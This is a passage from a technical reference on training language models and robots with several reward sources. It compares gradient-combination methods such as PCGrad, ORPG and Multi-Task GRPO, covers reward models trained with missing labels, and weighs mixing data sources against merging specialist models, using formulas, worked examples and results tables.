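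The main experiments trained simulated and real robots with many different preferences. Abdolmaleki and colleagues compared the resulting fronts by hypervolume, the volume of outcomes between a fixed poor result and the best trade-offs found. When a running humanoid had to balance speed against energy use, MO-MPO reached a hypervolume of 7.1 million, compared with 6.4 million for weighted sums. The gap widened when the energy penalty was ten times as large, with MO-MPO reaching 69 million and weighted sums 26 million. The methods tied on a task whose objectives were aligned. Weighted sums had the larger hypervolume on imitating human motion, which they attribute to policies that gave one objective too much or too little priority.

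### PCGrad: removing the conflicting part of a gradient

Gradient methods leave the rewards alone and change how the gradients from different tasks combine. The best known is PCGrad (projecting conflicting gradients), which Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed. When two gradients conflict, PCGrad subtracts from each the part that points against the other:

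$$g_i' = g_i - \frac{\langle g_i, g_j\rangle}{\lVert g_j\rVert^2}\, g_j$$

Suppose the maths gradient is (4, 0) and the chat gradient is (−1, 1). Their sum is (3, 1), which improves maths but makes chat worse, since its inner product with the chat gradient is −2. PCGrad changes the gradients to (2, 2) and (0, 1). Their sum is (2, 3), which improves both, although maths improves by a third less than with the original sum.

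When two tasks' gradients conflict, their sum is still the direction that raises the total reward fastest, so conflict alone isn't harmful. Yu and colleagues argue that it does damage when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the curvature is high. The gain on the dominant task is then smaller, and the loss on the other task larger, than their first-order estimates.

On simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, PCGrad learned all ten tasks in one set and about 70% of the fifty in a larger set, while ordinary joint training failed to learn half of the tasks in either. Separate agents for each task eventually did as well as PCGrad but needed about 2 million more samples on the smaller set and 15 million more on the larger. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) argues that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step. With more than two tasks, PCGrad's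 result also depends on the order of the projections, which is random.

PCGrad doesn't correct for differences in reward scale between sources. If the gradients don't conflict, it returns their plain sum, so multiplying one source's rewards by 20 still multiplies that source's contribution by 20.

### Gradient methods on language models

*ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether conflict is the main problem when a language model learns from two scores. The experiment trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 100 steps, with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The method, Objective-wise Reconciled Policy Gradient, computes a separate gradient for each score. It applies PCGrad's projection when the two gradients conflict, and otherwise reduces the imbalance between their lengths. By default, this adjustment moves the plain sum of the gradients part of the way toward a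 version in which gradients of lengths 4 and 1 contribute in the ratio 2 to 1.

| Rule for combining the gradients | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 5.193 | 6.695 |
| PCGrad | 5.212 | 6.710 |
| Balancing only | 5.563 | 6.859 |
| Balancing and projection | 5.589 | 6.904 |
| Conflict-averse gradient descent | 5.183 | 6.626 |

The PCGrad runs recorded no gradient conflicts, so PCGrad made the same updates as the plain sum would have, and the small difference between the two rows is due to chance. Nearly all of the improvement came from balancing gradients that did not conflict. The same reward models appear to have scored both the training and the test responses, so part of the gain could come from exploiting the reward models' errors.

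ORPG's balancing may do little for sources as different as maths and chat, because its strength is proportional to the cosine similarity of their gradients and falls to zero when they are orthogonal. If the gradients in a mixed run are as unequal as those Wu and colleagues measured, and as nearly orthogonal as the parameter changes in Zhu and colleagues' runs, ORPG would leave most of the imbalance uncorrected. Cai and colleagues' modular gradient surgery is a closer match, since they developed it on maths and chat.

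A second experiment on maths rewarded correctness and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. Fang and colleagues gave correctness priority by projecting only the length gradient when it conflicted with the correctness gradient. Accuracy averaged 66.7%, about a point above the starting model, and responses were 19% shorter. GRPO, GDPO and a related method shortened responses further, but their accuracy was only 59% to 61%. Without the projection, ORPG was 1.2 points less accurate, so the projection accounts for only a small part of its lead over these methods.

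The length score in that experiment is deliberately missing for some responses. ORPG compares lengths only among correct responses and gives incorrect ones a length advantage of zero, the neutral fill described earlier. Here the fill creates little incentive to be wrong, because the separate correctness score penalizes wrong answers. Separate gradients also suit scores that are missing for whole prompts. If a batch has no correctness scores, the correctness gradient is zero and ORPG uses the quality gradient unchanged.

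Other methods solve for the combination of gradients directly. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025), which also aligns language models with several objectives, rescales the gradients and then finds their shortest weighted average. Without the rescaling, the shorter gradient can dominate. For example, if two orthogonal gradients have lengths 4 and 1, their shortest weighted average contains 0.24 units of the first and 0.94 of the second.

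### Reward models trained with missing labels

Scores are also missing from the data that developers use to train reward models. One dataset may contain ratings for correctness and verbosity, and another only for honesty. Multi-attribute reward models such as ArmoRM predict a separate score for each attribute and learn from all the datasets together by leaving the missing labels out of the loss:

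$$L = \sum_i \sum_k m_{i,k}\,\big(f_k(x_i, y_i) - r_{i,k}\big)^2$$

Here f_k is the predicted score for attribute k, r the human rating, and m the availability mask from the start of this reference.

In this loss, filling a missing label with zero pulls the prediction toward zero, while masking the label has no effect on the prediction. The two are identical in a sum of rewards. Suppose honesty ratings average 0.8 and half of the examples have one. If the model can't tell the datasets apart, it learns to predict 0.4 on average with zero fill and 0.8 with masking. A policy update can use the same idea by computing an advantage or a gradient for each component before adding them up.

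When attributes share trainable layers, those with more labels still have more influence after masking, because an attribute with ten times as many labels contributes about ten times as many terms to the loss. Dividing each attribute's loss by its number of labels corrects this, but it also gives heavy weight to each label of a rarely labeled attribute, including any labels that are wrong.

Once trained, such a model scores every response on every attribute, so it could supply the missing scores in a reinforcement learning run. Its predictions for an attribute are most reliable on responses similar to those labeled for that attribute in training.

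### Multi-Task GRPO: protecting the weakest task

The weights in all these methods express a fixed preference. *Multi-Task GRPO* instead changes the weight of each task during training to help whichever task is behind. It starts from the goal of maximizing the average reward while limiting the difference between any two tasks. At each step, it updates a number ξ_k for every task k:

$$s_k = I_k + \lambda J_k, \qquad \xi_k \leftarrow \xi_k - \beta\, z_k \Big(s_k - \sum_j z_j s_j\Big), \qquad z = \mathrm{softmax}(\xi)$$

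J_k is the task's average reward, including a penalty for moving away from the starting model. I_k is the latest improvement in its GRPO objective, λ and β are constants, and the weights z add up to 1. A task gains weight when its combined signal s_k is below the weighted average. The GRPO objective can't serve as the measure of performance, because it is zero both when all responses to a prompt are right and when all are wrong. The improvement term keeps the weight from concentrating on one task. In a run that based the weights only on current rewards, almost all the weight went to the worst task, and another task received hardly any for long periods.

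A prompt whose responses all earn the same reward gives no gradient, so a task's influence on training can differ from its weight. If two tasks have equal weight, but 20% of the first task's prompts and 60% of the second's give no gradient, the first task supplies two thirds of the useful prompts. The method's sampler removes the prompts that give no gradient and draws new ones until each task reaches its intended share. It also draws more prompts in advance from tasks that lose many, in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ), up to a limit, where ρ is the share of the task's prompts that are removed. In this example, it would draw twice as many prompts from the second task as from the first.

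The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown (the number game described earlier), Zebra logic puzzles, and ARC, where the model infers a rule from examples. Ordinary GRPO reached 30.3% on its worst task and 52.0% on average. Adaptive weights without the sampler raised the worst task to 41.9% but lowered the average to 43.9%. In that run, ARC had an average weight of about 0.80 but supplied only about 45% of the useful prompts. The sampler with equal weights reached 54.6% on the worst task and 68.9% on average, and adding adaptive weights raised the worst task to 58.8%. DAPO, which replaces prompts that give no gradient but doesn't preserve the tasks' shares, reached 52.6% on the worst task and 65.2% on average. Most of the gain over GRPO therefore came from replacing those prompts.

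With nine tasks, the method's worst-task accuracy was 46.3%, about 6 points above DAPO and 16 above GRPO, though its average accuracy was somewhat lower. The best sequential run reached 41.1%. With a 7B model trained on maths, ARC and science questions, the method scored 37.6% on the worst task, compared with 25.0% for DAPO and 15.0% for GRPO. It reached DAPO's final level in 5.5 hours instead of 13.3.

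All these tasks had verifiers, and the paper leaves tasks without verifiers as an open problem. The difficulty appears in the running example, where the average total is 0.9 on maths and 0.4 on chat only because chat has no correctness score. The rule would shift weight toward chat as the weaker task, however good the chat responses were. Comparing tasks therefore requires a common scale, such as progress relative to a run on each source alone.

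The share of prompts that give a gradient would also differ between such sources. If each source has one scorer, a reward model almost never gives all responses to a chat prompt exactly the same score, while a verifier often does so on maths. If 40% of maths prompts therefore give no gradient, and nearly all chat prompts give one, maths makes up only about 37.5% of the useful prompts in an equal mixture.

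### Mixing sources or merging specialists

*To Mix or To Merge* compares mixed training with training a separate model on each source and then combining the models. It covers maths, programming, science, instruction following and tool use. All runs started from a version of Qwen3-4B-Base already trained on 14 million example answers.

The paper tested two ways of combining specialists. Weight merging adds up their parameter changes without further training. One version, TIES, first discards small changes and resolves cases where specialists changed a parameter in opposite directions. On-policy distillation trains a new model on its own responses, using the specialist for each domain as the teacher. The teacher assigns a probability to every token, so all domains get the same type of training signal and no score is missing.

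| Model | Average of nine benchmarks | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 48.0 | – |
| Mixed, 1,000 steps | 61.2 | 10,051 |
| Five specialists, 400 steps each, TIES | 61.0 | 15,779 |
| Five specialists, 400 steps each, distillation | 61.6 | 17,230 |
| Five specialists, 200 steps each, merged | 57.0 | – |

Mixing matched the merged specialists while using 58% of the GPU hours needed to train and distill them. With the same total number of steps, it scored 4.2 points higher. The mixed model beat the corresponding specialist on six of the nine benchmarks, losing on both programming tests and slightly on one science test. These results agree with Zhu and colleagues' finding that tasks with checkable answers interfere little with one another.

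Single benchmarks are weaker evidence of mutual benefit than these averages. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the mixed model scored 73.4% and the maths specialist scored 70.4%. The mixed model did better on twelve problems, worse on nine and equally well on nine. Its whole lead came from three problems, on each of which it scored 41 to 50 percentage points higher. The specialist was slightly ahead on the other 27 combined.

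Mixing did worse when each model had to judge whether its own reasoning was enough to support a correct answer. The mixed model averaged 58.1 on this test, compared with 82.3 after weight merging, 81.0 after distillation and 83.3 before reinforcement learning. Its score fell to 27.5 on instruction following, where about 93% of its responses were correct, so it apparently rejected most of its correct responses. The test counted any reply without a readable verdict as a rejection, so part of the drop could be a failure to follow the required format.

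Each domain in the mixed run kept its own verifier, and the maths, science and instruction-following rewards were all 0 or 1. The result is good evidence for mixing sources with similar scorers, but it doesn't cover mixing verifiers with reward models. Specialists have a clearer advantage in that case, because each can train with its own reward scale. Combining them still requires deciding how much to prioritise each domain, by setting the merging weights or each domain's share of the distillation prompts.
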